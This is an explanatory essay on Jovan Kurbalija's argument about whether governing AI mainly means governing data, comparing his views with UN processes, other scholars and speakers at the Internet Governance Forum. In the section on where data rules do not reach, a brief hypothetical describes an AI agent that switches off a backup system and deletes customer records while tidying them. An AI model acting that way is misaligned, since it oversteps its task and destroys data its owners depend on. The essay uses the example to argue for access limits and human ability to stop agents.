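# Jovan Kurbalija on data governance as the core of AI governance

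## Who is Jovan Kurbalija, and what does governing AI through data mean?

Jovan Kurbalija is a former diplomat who has worked since 1992 on how digital technology affects diplomacy and how governments should regulate that technology. He is the founding director of DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit organisation that trains diplomats, and head of the Geneva Internet Platform, a policy centre that Diplo runs. Much of his recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). One idea in the debates he joins is that governing AI largely means governing data.

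Data governance means the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, hold, use, share and move data, and on what conditions. AI governance means the rules and institutions that shape how people build, release and use AI systems. The World Bank divides data governance into four tasks: planning, writing rules and standards, enforcing them, and gathering the evidence to improve them. *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI, uses the same division. According to the article, policymakers have governed data of one kind or another for centuries. That is much of the appeal of governing AI through data, because AI is new and hard to regulate, while data law already exists.

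Taylor, de Souza and colleagues put the idea bluntly in the title of their academic paper, *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (2025). But Kurbalija said "data is just ingredients" in Digital Watch's January 2026 webinar, *Predictions*, and asked for a debate about knowledge instead.

### Career and institutions

Kurbalija was a Yugoslav diplomat, according to ICANNWiki's *Jovan Kurbalija*, before he set up a unit on information technology and diplomacy in 1992 at a training academy for diplomats in Malta. Ten years later the unit became DiploFoundation, with the governments of Malta and Switzerland as founders, according to the author's note in his *An Introduction to Internet Governance*. Its mission, according to Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation*, is "to increase the power of small and developing states", and it has trained more than 7,500 people. The Geneva Internet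 Platform supports research on digital policy and tries to connect specialists who work in separate fields. Diplo also runs the Digital Watch website, which publishes transcripts of many of the talks where Kurbalija has set out his views on AI, so the record of those views comes largely from his own organisation.

Kurbalija is best known for his textbook on internet governance, which first came out in 2004, reached its seventh edition in 2016 and has appeared in 11 languages. At the launch of the eighth edition in June 2025, he said he had thought he was finished with the book until confusion about AI drew him back (Digital Watch, *Book launch*, 2025). A friend who works in branding told him to put "AI governance" in the title. He kept "internet governance", arguing that disinformation, e-commerce and most other digital problems still reach people through the internet's protocols.

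The choice fits Kurbalija's general distrust of claims that a new technology needs a new system of government. By his account, much of today's digital order dates from the autumn of 1998, when ICANN, the body that manages internet names and numbers, was founded and Russia brought its first cybersecurity resolution to the UN. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Ancient history can bring clarity to AI regulation and digital diplomacy*, he also thinks courts should apply existing rules to AI, and legislators should add new ones only where there is a clear gap, as they once did for cybercrime and data protection. Data law looks attractive to someone with that outlook because it already exists.

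He has also worked in the UN processes where states discuss these questions. The oldest is the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which began with summits in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Member states reviewed it in 2025 (WSIS+20). Between the two summits, Kurbalija sat on the UN Working Group on Internet Governance. The Tunis summit led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's annual open meeting on digital policy, where governments, companies and campaigners debate but do not negotiate treaties. He advised the IGF's chairman from 2006 to 2010, according to Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija*.

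In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. It had 20 members, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as co-chairs, and nine months to report. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists Kurbalija and the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill as executive directors of the panel's secretariat, so he helped run the staff work but was not a panel member. He has since said that during the process he argued for "evolution, not revolution", meaning strengthening the IGF rather than starting afresh.

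Kurbalija traces the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in 2024, to the process that began with that panel. In the Compact, as the moderator of an IGF session explained in Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025), states called for a global dialogue on AI policy and a scientific panel on AI, and asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a working group on data governance. The working group is the only one of these bodies devoted entirely to data. The case for having one is that most data flows to cloud systems beyond any one government's control, as speakers pointed out at a July 2025 session, Digital Watch's *Data first in the AI era* (2025).

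Commentators disagree about whether the UN is the right place for this work. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe it as a leading force in AI governance and treat the choice of Guterres's successor as critical. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, think the UN is too slow for such a fast-moving field and worry that expanding its role would give non-democratic states too much influence.

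### From data to a working model

How much a rule about data can affect an AI system depends on the stage at which it applies, so it helps to go through how a company makes and runs a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

The developer begins by collecting text such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. Software then filters out duplicates, spam and anything else the developer does not want, and the rest becomes the training data. A data rule can control whether the developer may copy a particular novel or medical record. *4 levels of AI regulation*, by the campaign group PauseAI, goes further and includes a ban on training with material that could teach a model hacking or how to make biological weapons.

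A data rule at this stage cannot stop the developer from finding a substitute. Kurbalija's chapter "AI Diplomacy", in Stückelberger, Merchán Rocamora and colleagues' *AI Governance Ethics* (2024), describes how companies have turned to synthetic data, which other AI systems generate, partly to get around privacy and copyright problems. But models that learn from other models' output can develop lasting flaws, and their answers grow more uniform.

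In the next step, training, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each a number. Kurbalija's slides *Demystifying AI* (2024) show the sentence "National flags are symbolic representations of countries" as a row of such numbers, with 8202 for "flags" and 527 for "are". The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model receives "National flags are" and gives "symbolic" a one-in-ten chance, the penalty is about 2.3; at one in two, it is about 0.7. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text.

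At the training stage, a data rule can require the developer to keep and publish a record of the training data. Kurbalija ends his chapter's discussion of data by suggesting that regulators press companies to be more open about their sources. But a data rule cannot remove a book from the finished weights, because the book's influence is spread over a huge set of numbers along with everyone else's. The only sure remedy is to train the model again without it. Developers also go on to train the model with people's ratings of its answers, and with its own attempts at problems whose solutions a computer can check. Much of that data did not exist before the developer made it, so rules about collecting other people's data apply to little of it.

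Then the company deploys the model. It may run the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. At this stage, a data rule can control what information an organisation feeds into the system, such as whether a hospital may send patient files to a server abroad, but not what people do with the answers. For example, a model trained only on licensed text can still write a convincing fraudulent e-mail.

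Finally, using AI creates new data. People type in questions, upload documents and correct mistakes, and the provider may store this data and train the next model on it. Sabbah and Uziel describe this as a loop in which social activity feeds back into models. A data rule can forbid the provider from training on users' conversations without their consent. But a rule written for personal data cannot protect the content of a conversation once the names are removed. In the January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija gave the example of an AI tool that summarises online meetings, which he said captures "insights, reflections, some possible wisdom". A foreign ministry's reasoning about its next negotiation is not personal data in the ordinary sense, but the ministry would not want to lose it.

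### Four places to intervene

A government that wants to change this process can act on computing hardware, data, models or uses. Kurbalija made the same division in his 2024 slides and called it the "AI governance pyramid". He calls the model layer "algorithm" and the use layer "apps".

| Layer | What it supplies | Legal tools | Main actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computing power | Standards, trade rules, export controls, sanctions | Chip makers, cloud operators, standards bodies, governments |
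| Data | Source material | Data protection and privacy law, rules on business data | Governments, international organisations, industry, universities |
| Models | Capabilities | Technical standards, compliance, open-source models | Governments, international organisations, large technology companies, civil society, media |
| Uses | Practical applications | Consumer protection, competition law, e-commerce rules | Technology firms of all sizes, governments, international organisations, civil society, technical community, consumer groups |

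Copyright is missing from the data row, which is odd, because his chapter of the same year treats it as one of the main disputes about data. By then, writers, musicians and publishers had sued AI companies over the use of their work.

Governments already act on all four. Hardware is attractive to regulate because so few places make it. The United States Studies Centre's *Compute capacity chokepoints offer a novel regulatory framework for AI* describes a very narrow supply chain for advanced chips, which has made export controls workable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies mainly to companies that develop the most advanced models. The European Union's AI Act, in Kurbalija's description, governs AI "largely at the level of applications/uses", though it also has transparency duties for the makers of general models.

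Calling data the core ranks one row of the table above the other three. It could mean that data matters most to what a model becomes, so that changing the training data changes the model more than changing the chips would. Or it could mean that regulating data has the most effect for the effort. The second claim does not follow from the first, though people confuse the two. For example, fire needs oxygen, but fire codes mostly cover things like wiring and exits.

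In January 2026, Kurbalija complained that some 80 per cent of investment goes into technology and hardware and brings only marginal improvement, while investors neglect knowledge and data, skills and the way organisations work. His comparison is about investment and leaves open where to regulate.

Sabbah and Uziel sort AI governance into three layers (infrastructure, models and social uses) and treat data as something that cuts across them rather than as a layer of its own. For example, a rule that hiring software must treat applicants fairly applies to a use, but a developer may have to change the data behind the model to comply. This view seems to support the claim that data is the core of AI governance, but it also makes the claim less informative. If a fairness rule for employers counts as data governance because someone must adjust a dataset to comply, then almost any AI rule does.

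### A weak reading and a strong one

It is worth separating two versions of the thesis, because the evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

The weak reading, that nobody can govern AI well without data rules, is hard to deny. Without them, authors and patients have no say over how their books and medical files are used, and the public cannot find out what a model was trained on. But this reading doesn't make data special, because governing AI well also requires some rules on uses and may also require rules on hardware.

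On the strong reading, AI governance is mostly a matter of data rules. A country with a capable data protection authority, sound copyright law and some control over data that leaves its territory would have most of what it needs to govern AI, and other AI rules would only fill the remaining gaps. This claim goes much further than the weaker reading and would need a more substantial argument to support it.

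The title that Taylor and colleagues chose suggests the strong reading, but they define governing data broadly. They review data trusts, cooperatives, commons and indigenous data sovereignty, which are all ways for groups to hold or control data together, and judge them by four benchmarks: public infrastructure and public goods, inclusiveness, contestability and accountability, and global responsibility. The test is whether a scheme would redistribute power, which goes well beyond privacy law. Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, welcomed the benchmarks as a vision but countered that powerful interests are now consolidating around AI. The team replied to its critics that September in *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people* (2025). By adding "also", the team concedes a lot, because a claim that includes markets, institutions and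 people is close to the weak reading.

Others reject the strong reading outright. *It's just distributed computing*, a paper that compares five proposals for governing AI, argues that real authority over AI capabilities would require controlling data, computing power, networks and software all at once. The author regards that as total control of computing and therefore doubts the whole project of "governing AI". One can see the difficulty for data without going that far, since even PauseAI, which wants strict limits on training, accepts that such limits leave hardware and algorithms free to spread.

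*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends identifying the harm as precisely as possible and then finding the actor best placed to prevent it. This offers a more practical way to test the strong reading. If a company trained a model on a novelist's books without permission, the company collecting the data is best placed to prevent the harm, so a data rule fits. If a bank rejects loan applicants unfairly, data rules may help, but the bank makes the decision and can be told to change it. If someone commits fraud with a downloaded open-weight model, it is too late to act on the training data, and the police and the banks have to deal with the fraud.

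## Does Kurbalija think data is the core of AI governance?

Kurbalija's writing and remarks from late 2023 to early 2026 suggest that he does not hold the strong reading. When he ranked the four layers as places to regulate, he put uses first. He would probably accept the weak reading, since he wants data protection and more openness about training data. But over those years he came to think that "data" is the wrong word for much of what AI companies take from people.

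### His position from 2023 to early 2025

In *How can we deal with AI risks?*, published in November 2023, a week after the UK's AI Safety Summit, Kurbalija complained that governments were paying too much attention to human extinction and too little to nearer problems. He listed the protection of data and intellectual property among the immediate risks, along with job losses, fake videos and new cybersecurity threats. Data plays a larger part in his warning that, within five to ten years, a few companies might monopolize AI knowledge "just as they currently control people's data". He proposed data law as one of several remedies, along with competition law and intellectual property law.

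He returned to the theme in a January 2024 webinar. Diplo's own AI system wrote the summary, Digital Watch's *AI and Digital Predictions for 2024 report* (2024), which warns that it may contain mistakes, so it is a guide to his views but not his exact words. According to the summary, he said that data in context is worth more than raw data, and that the best way to regulate AI may be to apply existing laws, such as those on consumer and data protection. The summary also says he expected the largest developers to use up the available data soon, after which small, high-quality datasets would matter more. That prediction is a reason to think data is important for building models, but it doesn't show which part of AI governments should regulate.

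Kurbalija came closest to the data thesis in his 2024 chapter for Stückelberger and colleagues. On its last page he predicted that data privacy, ownership and cross-border flows would "continue to be central to AI diplomacy". But he listed data as one of five challenges, alongside the gap between rich and poor countries, emerging safety risks, shared ethical frameworks, and AI in war and peacebuilding. His prediction is also about diplomacy, and states may spend years negotiating over data because they disagree about it, even if some other kind of rule would do more to change how AI systems behave.

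Kurbalija does not rank data above other topics in the body of the chapter either. He surveys the economy, the environment, safety and security, and human rights before a section called "Protection of Data and Knowledge". He covers privacy under human rights, and copyright and synthetic data in the later section. He pairs data with knowledge in the heading but does not explain the difference.

He began to explain it on 8 January 2025, in a forecasting webinar that Digital Watch (2025) transcribed. He showed his pyramid of hardware, data, algorithms and uses, and said of the data layer, "You can notice that I added knowledge." He said that an AI system that processes one of his blog posts is processing his knowledge. He saw the *New York Times* copyright case and a Tennessee law that protects singers from imitations of their voices as signs that the law was moving the same way.

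In the same talk he gave his clearest answer on where to regulate, saying "we start from the uses". His model was the internet, where he said regulators dealt with what people did online and mostly left technical standards alone. He added a much older principle, that whoever runs an activity, whether a local shop or an AI service, should answer for its risks as well as keep its gains. When a participant asked about military drones, he replied that an army using AI drones should answer for them under the Hague and Geneva Conventions, an answer that does not depend on the data used to train the drones' software.

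Another participant asked whether states might agree on an AI treaty. Kurbalija said he tells students who propose one to draft it on one page, article by article. He advised writing rules on specific problems, such as hate speech or the protection of indigenous knowledge, rather than on AI itself.

He did expect a lot of activity on the data and knowledge layer in 2025. He wanted regulators to leave the algorithm layer alone. He argued that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very strong model for about $5 million on older chips, which made the size and power of models a poor target for rules. He admitted that this was controversial. A year later he added that large language models had reached a plateau, but their rapid progress during 2026 has since proved him wrong about that.

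### From data to knowledge

By June 2025, Kurbalija's main theme was knowledge, the word he had added to the pyramid. "AI is about knowledge," he said in the IGF's main session on AI, which Digital Watch transcribed. "It's not just about data." He said that "knowledge" had been the key term in the documents of the Geneva and Tunis summits but had since vanished from UN texts, including the Global Digital Compact, leaving only data.

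Kurbalija is partly right about the wording. The declaration that governments adopted in Geneva in 2003 opens with the aim of a society where everyone can create, use and share information and knowledge. But "information" was also a key term, as the name World Summit on the Information Society shows, and in January 2025 Kurbalija himself had said more carefully that the two words appeared together. The newer emphasis on data is real, since one of the Compact's five objectives is about data governance. Kurbalija offered no count or quotation to support the claim that the word "knowledge" had gone entirely. His argument does not need that claim, because a text can mention knowledge in passing and still contain no commitments about who controls it.

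Guilherme Canela of UNESCO, one of the moderators, gave him some support. Canela said that *Towards Knowledge Societies*, a report UNESCO published around the time of the Tunis summit, was still among the most downloaded in its online library every week. Kurbalija praised the report but replied that UNESCO had itself retreated, and that data was more prominent in its recommendation on the ethics of AI. He suggested that people download the report because they understand what knowledge is, while data seems abstract to them.

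Later in the session Kunle Olorundare, president of the Internet Society's Nigerian chapter, argued for something close to the view that data is the core of AI governance. He agreed that AI's end product is knowledge but said that everything depends on how people gather the data, because a dataset inherits the biases of whoever collects it. Kurbalija did not take up the argument about data collection and spoke about bias more generally. He said that the law should deal with illegal bias and with bias that threatens communities, but that the "obsession" with removing every other bias had been dangerous, since all people have biases from their culture and age. He wanted knowledge to be attributed, so that a community's oral or written knowledge could circulate widely without losing its link to the people who produced it.

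In the January 2026 webinar where he called data an ingredient, Kurbalija said that knowledge should become the keyword of the year's governance debate. According to Digital Watch's summary, he had spent some of Christmas analysing his own vocabulary and found three to four thousand words and about 30 frameworks for thinking. He wondered whether a system that captured them would threaten his independence of mind. He warned that if people hand everything they know to a few central systems, they could end up worse off than feudal peasants, who at least kept some power to choose.

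One can piece the argument together from these talks. People create knowledge when they put facts in context and draw conclusions from them. AI systems learn this knowledge from articles, conversations and meeting notes. The law protects personal details and the wording of texts much better than it protects the conclusions. So a company could obey the rules on personal data and copyright and still absorb much of what a profession or a community knows. If only a few companies can do this, they can later charge everyone else for access to that knowledge.

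The idea of capture is the weak point. A company that learns someone's method does not deprive them of it, so Kurbalija has to show some other loss, such as lost credit, lost income or growing dependence on the company. At the IGF he said that Diplo had put very specific knowledge into large AI systems and found that the systems took it and repackaged it. He did not describe the test, so it is unclear whether the systems had learned the material permanently or were only repeating what someone had typed earlier in the same conversation. Only permanent learning would let the company pass the knowledge on to other customers.

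In one way, Kurbalija's move from data to knowledge widens the data thesis. He keeps knowledge on the same layer as data and accepts that AI's knowledge rests on data, so someone who wants to govern AI through its inputs can follow him and count more things as inputs. But the thesis also loses its main practical advantage, which is that data law and its regulators already exist, because few countries have anything like a data protection authority for knowledge.

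Kurbalija doesn't seem worried by this. At the IGF he said that existing instruments could deal with the questions of bias and knowledge, and that debates about ethics and philosophy distracted from using them. This seems hard to reconcile with his complaint that people debating data protection overlook what AI systems are capturing. Changing the keyword would make little practical difference if current law already protects knowledge, but if it doesn't, legislators would need to write new law.

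### What a knowledge rule would cover

The gap is easier to see with examples. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and copyright covers the way an author expresses something but leaves the underlying facts, ideas and methods free. The details vary by country, but in general the two cover the following material like this:

| Material a model might learn from | Data protection | Copyright |
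|---|---|---|
| A patient's file | Covers it while someone can identify the patient | Seldom matters |
| A published novel | Seldom matters | Covers the text but not its ideas |
| A singer's voice | Often covers it as information about a person | Covers the song and the recording but not the sound of the voice |
| An engineer's trick for fixing a pump, typed into a chatbot | Covers the engineer's name but not the trick | Covers the wording at most |
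| A village's oral knowledge of when to plant | Covers very little | Covers very little, since there may be no written text or single author |

A knowledge rule would make the most difference to the engineer and the village. Trade secret law may help the engineer's employer, but only while the firm keeps the trick secret. The singer's case suggests that a legislature can also fill such gaps one at a time without adopting a general theory of knowledge, as Tennessee did for voices.

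Kurbalija has mentioned several quite different ideas for a rule but has not drafted one. In the chapter he reports a proposal for a "learn right", which would work alongside copyright and govern how companies use content for training. At the IGF he asked for attribution and raised the possibility of sharing model weights. According to the summary of the January 2024 webinar, he said both that knowledge should belong to the people who create it and that it should remain the common heritage of mankind. Those two aims conflict if ownership lets creators stop others from using their knowledge, but not if it only entitles them to credit. Scientists, for example, can expect a citation but cannot stop anyone from using a published result.

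Whether attribution is feasible depends on how the system works. Some systems search a collection of documents when someone asks a question, give the relevant passages to the model, and list the documents below the answer. A rule could require such a list. Tracing an answer that comes from the weights alone is much harder, because training mixes the influence of millions of texts. According to the January 2024 summary, Kurbalija said that attribution is technically possible. That is right for systems that search documents, but it would be misleading if applied to most of what a model learns in training.

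Copyright also leaves ideas free for a reason. If everyone needed the engineer's permission to use the trick, far fewer pumps would get fixed. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, raised a related problem at the IGF. Many AI companies rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law that Kakkar said was meant to stop big publishers from hoarding knowledge and to let ordinary people build on it. Now some of the world's largest companies use that exception to build their models. This suggests a narrower rule than a general right over ideas. People would stay free to learn from each other, and only companies that collect knowledge on an enormous scale would have duties.

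### The case for starting with data

Other authors put data first with much less hesitation. In *Six reasons why Data Governance is the bedrock for AI Governance* (2023), Stefaan Verhulst of The GovLab, a research centre, and Friederike Schüür of UNICEF describe successful AI governance as "at its core, reliant on" good rules and habits for handling data. They complain that the many new committees and summits on AI overlook data, and that the result is a fragmented approach.

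The complaint has some merit. Most efforts to govern AI have focused relatively little on data, including the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. Data also enters early in a model's development, so a single rule on medical records can affect every model that companies train on them and every product they build on those models. A regulator who regulates only how AI is used has to deal with the products one by one, often after someone has been hurt.

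Still, "reliant on" and "bedrock" imply only that data governance is necessary for AI governance, which may also need other things. Unless Verhulst and Schüür can show that good data governance would solve most AI problems by itself, their argument supports only the weak reading, which few people dispute.

*Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people* considers whether the "AI wars" have made data governance obsolete, and what arguments remain for resisting its capture. It replies to commentaries on whether data governance is "still relevant" to a more just use of technology. Taylor and colleagues have thus had to defend a more modest position than the title of their paper on governing AI through data justice suggested, since data governance can be relevant without being the core of AI governance.

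In the Global Digital Compact, UN member states assign data governance to the CSTD working group and AI to other bodies. The working group is supposed to move countries from differing national and regional approaches towards shared principles and compatible practices. That would benefit AI developers, but it would also help where no AI is involved, such as when a bank sends payments abroad or two health ministries compare infection rates. On this view, data governance is a foundation for AI governance but also has purposes of its own.

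Melinda Claybaugh, director of privacy policy at Meta, made a different objection to new AI rules at the IGF. Claybaugh said that laws on copyright, data use, misinformation and safety existed before ChatGPT, and that governments should check whether they still work before regulating the technology itself. Meta has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is close to Kurbalija's own preference for existing law. In *Do we really need specialised AI regulation?*, Kurbalija (2025) argues that courts can deal with deepfakes under current rules, as they did with earlier harms on the internet. *It's just distributed computing*, the paper that doubts the whole project of governing AI, also uses case studies to trace today's public worries about AI back to large-scale machine learning in the early years of the internet.

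This gives the data thesis only limited support, because Claybaugh lists data law alongside three other kinds of law and doesn't argue that it is the most important. Kakkar also gave a reason to doubt that old laws will be enough. Competition law already existed when the big internet platforms appeared, but over two decades it proved a poor fit for companies that charge users nothing and grow stronger with every new user. Data protection law could prove a poor fit for AI in the same way.

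### Where data rules do not reach

The harder problem for the strong reading is that a model can do damage even if its developer collected all its training data lawfully. Claybaugh said that Meta tests its open models before release, but other people then add their own data and build their own applications, and Meta cannot see or predict what they do. A rule about training data would not stop one of them from using the model to run a scam.

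AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software, raise a similar problem. Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy up its customer records, and the agent switches off a backup system that is in its way. If the agent then deletes the records, data protection law may well apply, because the company had a duty to keep them safe. But that law deals with the loss of the records, and preventing the next accident requires limiting what the agent can access, testing how it behaves when something blocks it, and making sure a person can stop it. If the agent had switched off a water pump instead, the accident might not have involved any personal data.

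In a January 2026 webinar, Kurbalija said that AI agents would not be the critical development of the year. But he saw a related danger in the connections that let one company's software call another company's AI. According to the webinar's summary, Diplo alone has close to 500 of these connections, and he regards each as a possible way in for an attacker. Data protection law requires companies to secure the personal data that passes through them, but an attacker who uses one to take control of a machine is mainly a problem for cybersecurity rules.

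Kurbalija's answer to all these cases is liability. At the IGF he said that if Diplo's AI system, which was reporting on the session, attributed false statements to a panellist, he would be responsible, because he runs Diplo and nobody forced him to build the system. According to Digital Watch, he wants the same principle to apply to everyone who develops, deploys or benefits from AI, and he blames Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, for letting companies escape it. Digital Watch's *How early internet choices shaped today’s AI* describes his view that AI companies now benefit from the same logic. Section 230 may not cover chatbots, however, because they generate text themselves rather than hosting what users post.

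Liability covers the scam and the runaway agent in a way that data rules do not, but it is easiest to apply when one organisation builds the system, runs it and publishes the results, as Diplo does. With an open-weight model, three different parties in three countries may do these things. Claybaugh told the IGF that it is still difficult to determine who is responsible for what along that chain. Kurbalija said there were "nuances" in the principle but did not say how he would divide responsibility.

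## Who should control data and knowledge when they cross borders?

Kurbalija's example of an AI tool that summarises an online meeting shows how quickly people lose control of what they know. Suppose a trade official in Belgrade hosts a video call with colleagues in Nairobi and Geneva to solve a customs problem, and one of them uses a summariser from an American company. Several countries' laws apply to the conversation, and they protect different parts of it.

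### From the recording to the model

Participants in an online meeting can lose control of their data soon after it starts. The host can switch off the meeting software's own recorder, but anyone on the call can run a separate tool without telling the others. Kurbalija gave this example in the January 2026 webinar that Digital Watch transcribed, and he thought somebody had activated a summariser in that meeting. Data protection law covers the recording because voices and names identify people, and some places also require everyone's consent.

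Next, the software turns the sound into a transcript and then a summary. Under European-style data protection law, the host's ministry is usually the "controller", meaning it decides what the transcript is for and must answer requests to see or delete it. Copyright offers little control. In some countries a speaker gains copyright in remarks once someone records them, but a summary uses different words. In the United States, a summary that AI wrote by itself has no copyright because the law requires a human author.

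The transcript then sits on the provider's servers, and what happens to it depends mostly on the contract. A business contract often forbids the provider to train on customers' material, while a free personal account often allows it unless the user objects. The officials in Nairobi and Geneva never saw the terms the host accepted, and the host's ministry may not have seen them either. At the July 2025 session on data that Digital Watch recorded, an audience member described employees who upload company documents to their own ChatGPT accounts, which leaves the employer with no contract to enforce. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, American courts can also order the provider to hand over data it keeps abroad.

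Finally, the provider may want to train its next model on the transcript. If it does so for its own purposes, European-style law makes it a controller too, and it needs its own legal reason. But it can avoid most of a controller's duties by removing everything that identifies the speakers. Deleting the transcript after training would be too late, and the officials would have no practical way to find out what the model had learned from them.

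So the contract does most of the work of protecting what the officials worked out together, and only one of them agreed to it.

### Why ownership fits badly

At the Internet Governance Forum's main session on AI in June 2025, Kurbalija asked whether the knowledge the session produced should belong to the people in the room, their organisations, the forum or somebody else, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Steve MacFeely, chief statistician of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told the July 2025 session that as people recognise the value of data, they will treat it as a commodity and claim to own it.

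Ownership works less well for data than for a bicycle, which only one person can ride at a time. A provider that returns a transcript can keep a perfect copy, whereas a thief who returns a bicycle no longer has it.

Ownership is harder to settle when several people develop an idea together. Suppose the official in Nairobi describes the customs problem, the one in Geneva suggests a fix and the host spots a flaw in it. If all three own the result and each has a veto, none of them can use it in their next job without asking the other two. If each can license it alone, one careless participant can give it to the provider on everyone's behalf. The group wants to use the idea freely and stop a company from absorbing it, but neither rule achieves both.

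In *Data is the new natural resource. Who decides how it's used?*, published by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, Isabel de Sola Criado of the UN's digital office prefers to compare data to soil rather than oil. She means that a society should keep its data in good enough condition to produce something everyone can use. The comparison is attractive, but soil also has owners, and people have long fought over it.

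IT for Change (2026), an Indian non-profit, offers a more useful approach in its submission to the UN working group on data governance. It asks separately who generates data, who aggregates it, who gains from it, who controls its reuse and who captures its value. These questions can have different answers, so nobody would need to own the summary. The three officials could have the right to be credited and to refuse its use in training, their ministries could keep it, and the provider could store it for a month in return for a fee.

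At the IGF, Kurbalija left the choice between ownership and credit open, saying that a community's knowledge "belongs to somebody or should be attributed".

### Keeping knowledge local and making it portable

Kurbalija's simplest remedy is to avoid sending knowledge away, by having people or organisations build and run AI locally on their own knowledge. He calls this "bottom-up AI". In January 2026 he predicted that many people would soon have a personal AI on their phones, and said the important question was whether it would report to a central system, as a fitness tracker does, or stay under its owner's control.

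If the ministry in Belgrade ran the summariser on its own server, no outside provider could train on the call. The officials in Nairobi and Geneva would still have to trust the ministry. Avoiding outside AI tools entirely is also difficult. Even Diplo, which develops AI in-house, still connects to them.

Kurbalija also wants AI systems to credit their sources. At the IGF he complained of an "AI Bermuda Triangle" where people's knowledge disappears before turning up in someone else's product. A local system that searches the ministry's files could do this.

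His proposal for sharing is more unusual. He advised the IGF to agree on standards for model weights first, and then to work out how to share weights and, through them, knowledge. For example, three customs agencies could each train a model on their own cases and exchange the weights without sending any case files across a border. This would improve privacy, but less than it seems, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. An agency also couldn't recall copies of weights it had sent abroad, just as it couldn't recall copies of files. Much would depend on the terms of the exchange, which Kurbalija did not specify.

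He also wants standards because people who leave a social media platform usually cannot take their network of contacts with them, and he fears that AI customers will get stuck in the same way. He credited the EU's Digital Services Act with trying to fix this for social media, but the rules he seems to have meant are mostly in the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms let users take their data elsewhere. He wants people to be able to move from OpenAI to Anthropic's Claude or to DeepSeek and bring their knowledge with them.

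How much they could bring depends on the form it takes. Weights are useful only in the model whose training produced them and would be meaningless in one with a different design.

| What a customer has built up | Can the customer take it away? | Would it work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Yes | Yes |
| Chat history and saved instructions | Often, if the provider offers a download | Mostly, though another model may respond differently |
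| Extra training on a closed model | Usually not | No |
| Extra training on an open-weight model | Yes, if the customer or its supplier holds the files | Only with the same underlying model |
| A complete open-weight model | Yes, if the licence allows it | Yes, on suitable hardware |

A portability law could therefore make documents and chat histories much easier to move. For model weights, the practical approach is to choose an open-weight model at the start, which is close to what Kurbalija recommends.

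The companies that benefit from lock-in have little reason to cooperate. When the moderator of the January webinar asked whether the AI systems that Diplo's students build are interoperable, Kurbalija replied that they are, within Diplo, but Diplo cannot impose standards on the big companies. Governments could, but then it matters who drafts the standards. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, points out that standards contain the assumptions of the people who write them, and that everyone else pays to adapt to them.

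### Where openness and sovereignty pull apart

Kurbalija expects the digital world to split further around the United States, China and perhaps the European Union. He said in January 2026 that the internet's technical core is still unified, since people can send e-mails and reach websites everywhere. But he warned that the US legal system could force ICANN, a Californian organisation, to remove a country's domain. He doubts this will happen, because it would hurt American interests too.

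MacFeely described a similar split as "three digital kingdoms", which give control of data to individuals, to the state or to companies. He didn't say which was where, but he presumably meant Europe, China and the United States, in that order. He said it is unclear how data can move safely between places with such different ideas about who should control it.

Kurbalija said a country or group of countries "can adopt the rules according to their interests", and that American companies have no business telling Germany, given its history, how to treat Nazi material online.

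That argument was about content and is harder to apply to data localisation, the requirement that data stay in the country. A German rule on Nazi material mainly affects what people in Germany see. A Serbian rule on where to store the customs call would also affect the officials in Nairobi and Geneva, and Kenya and Switzerland could claim the same right over the recording. The principle that each state makes the rules for its own territory doesn't determine which of the three countries' rules should apply.

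Localisation might not keep knowledge at home either. A company could store the transcripts in Serbia, train a model there and export only the weights, which would take much of what the officials knew out of the country even though the data stayed. This is the best practical argument for Kurbalija's preference for talking about knowledge, since a rule that mentions only data would not cover the export.

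Local AI also depends on openness, because a ministry that wants its own system will almost certainly start with an open-weight model that a company, probably a foreign one, trained on text from many countries. If every government kept its country's text within its borders, those models would cover less of the world and be less useful to the ministry. Kurbalija's programme therefore needs models and general knowledge to cross borders freely while a ministry's private reasoning stays local. These aims are compatible, but someone has to decide where general knowledge ends and private reasoning begins, and he has not said where that boundary should be.

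Governments face this problem even within their own borders. Mlindi Mashologu, a senior official in South Africa's communications ministry, told the IGF that the country's privacy law restricts the use of people's information without their consent, but the government would like to use some of it for the public good. Speaking generally, Kurbalija advised governments at the session to try to achieve both aims in such choices and, where they can't, to make the trade-off openly.

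### Can anyone help the citizen?

Kurbalija judges digital institutions by whether they can protect an ordinary person's interests. He gives the example of a man in Serbia who had built a business on YouTube. YouTube removed his channel and ignored him, and his government could not help. Kurbalija said only the US and Chinese governments could have. He sees this as a failure of the basic bargain in which citizens pay taxes and serve in the army and the state protects them in return. He avoids the big AI summits because they rarely address this problem.

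He did not say why YouTube removed the channel, and the company may have had a good reason. But even someone who has broken the rules should be able to get an answer.

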